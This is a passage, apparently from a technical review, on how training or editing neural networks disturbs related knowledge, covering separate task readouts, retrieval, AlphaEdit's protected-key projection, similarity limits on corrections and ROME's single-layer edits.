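The choice of examples matters as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues mixed 500 unrelated questions into the training for each false fact, and many nearby facts still changed. Making the model keep its original behaviour on a small set of facts with popular answers reduced the damage more than using facts chosen by similarity or without regard to popularity. However, the model might then fail to update a popular fact when it should.

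### Keeping tasks apart

Giving each task its own parameters prevents training on one task from overwriting another's. Lanzillotta and colleagues found a much smaller gap between codes and readout when each task had its own readout. But this approach requires identifying which task each input belongs to, which is often the hard part. Separate readouts also don't protect the shared layers below them.

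Separating everything would remove the interference, but it would also remove the benefit of earlier learning. Similarly, Holton and colleagues' splitters avoided interference but learned less from task A. A language model can separate new facts even further by looking them up in an external source, which leaves its weights unchanged. Baser and colleagues point out that the model may then misinterpret what it finds, or that the source may be wrong.

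Another approach keeps shared parameters but restricts changes to directions that old items don't use. The editing method AlphaEdit collects the keys of the facts it should preserve and removes any part of each update that would act on them, so the values for those keys don't change.

Correcting the output for one input without changing the output for another becomes harder as their codes become more similar. Huang and colleagues show that if a new key has cosine similarity d with a protected key, the largest possible correction for a given size of weight change is proportional to √(1 − d²). At d = 0.99, this is only 14% of its value for perpendicular keys. At d = 1, which is the case when A and B have merged, no correction is possible.

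The guarantee also covers only the keys the method collects. In the comparison of five editing methods, AlphaEdit had the highest rate of unwanted changes, 71%, although it was also better than average at producing the wanted ones. Huang and colleagues improved on earlier methods by planning the new values for related facts together, making smaller corrections where a key was close to a protected one. They also added a check that blocks an edit if the planned values no longer produce the right answers. This avoids some damage by leaving the old fact in place.

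A network could instead learn perpendicular codes from the start, but these use up dimensions quickly and can't help restore one another. In the networks of Prieto and colleagues, related words had overlapping directions, so each helped restore the others. This depends on the words still appearing together as they did in training. Overlap is therefore most useful when the relations between items stay the same, and most harmful when one item changes and the others don't.

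### Limiting which layers learn

Bindra and Panwar's digit classifiers forgot less but generalised less well when only their first layer was trained. ROME, a method for editing language models, restricts learning even more by changing a single table of weights in one layer, but the experiments on false facts show that this doesn't prevent widespread damage. Every fact that passes through that layer uses the same table, so confining a change to one layer helps only if the codes that reach it are already far enough apart.
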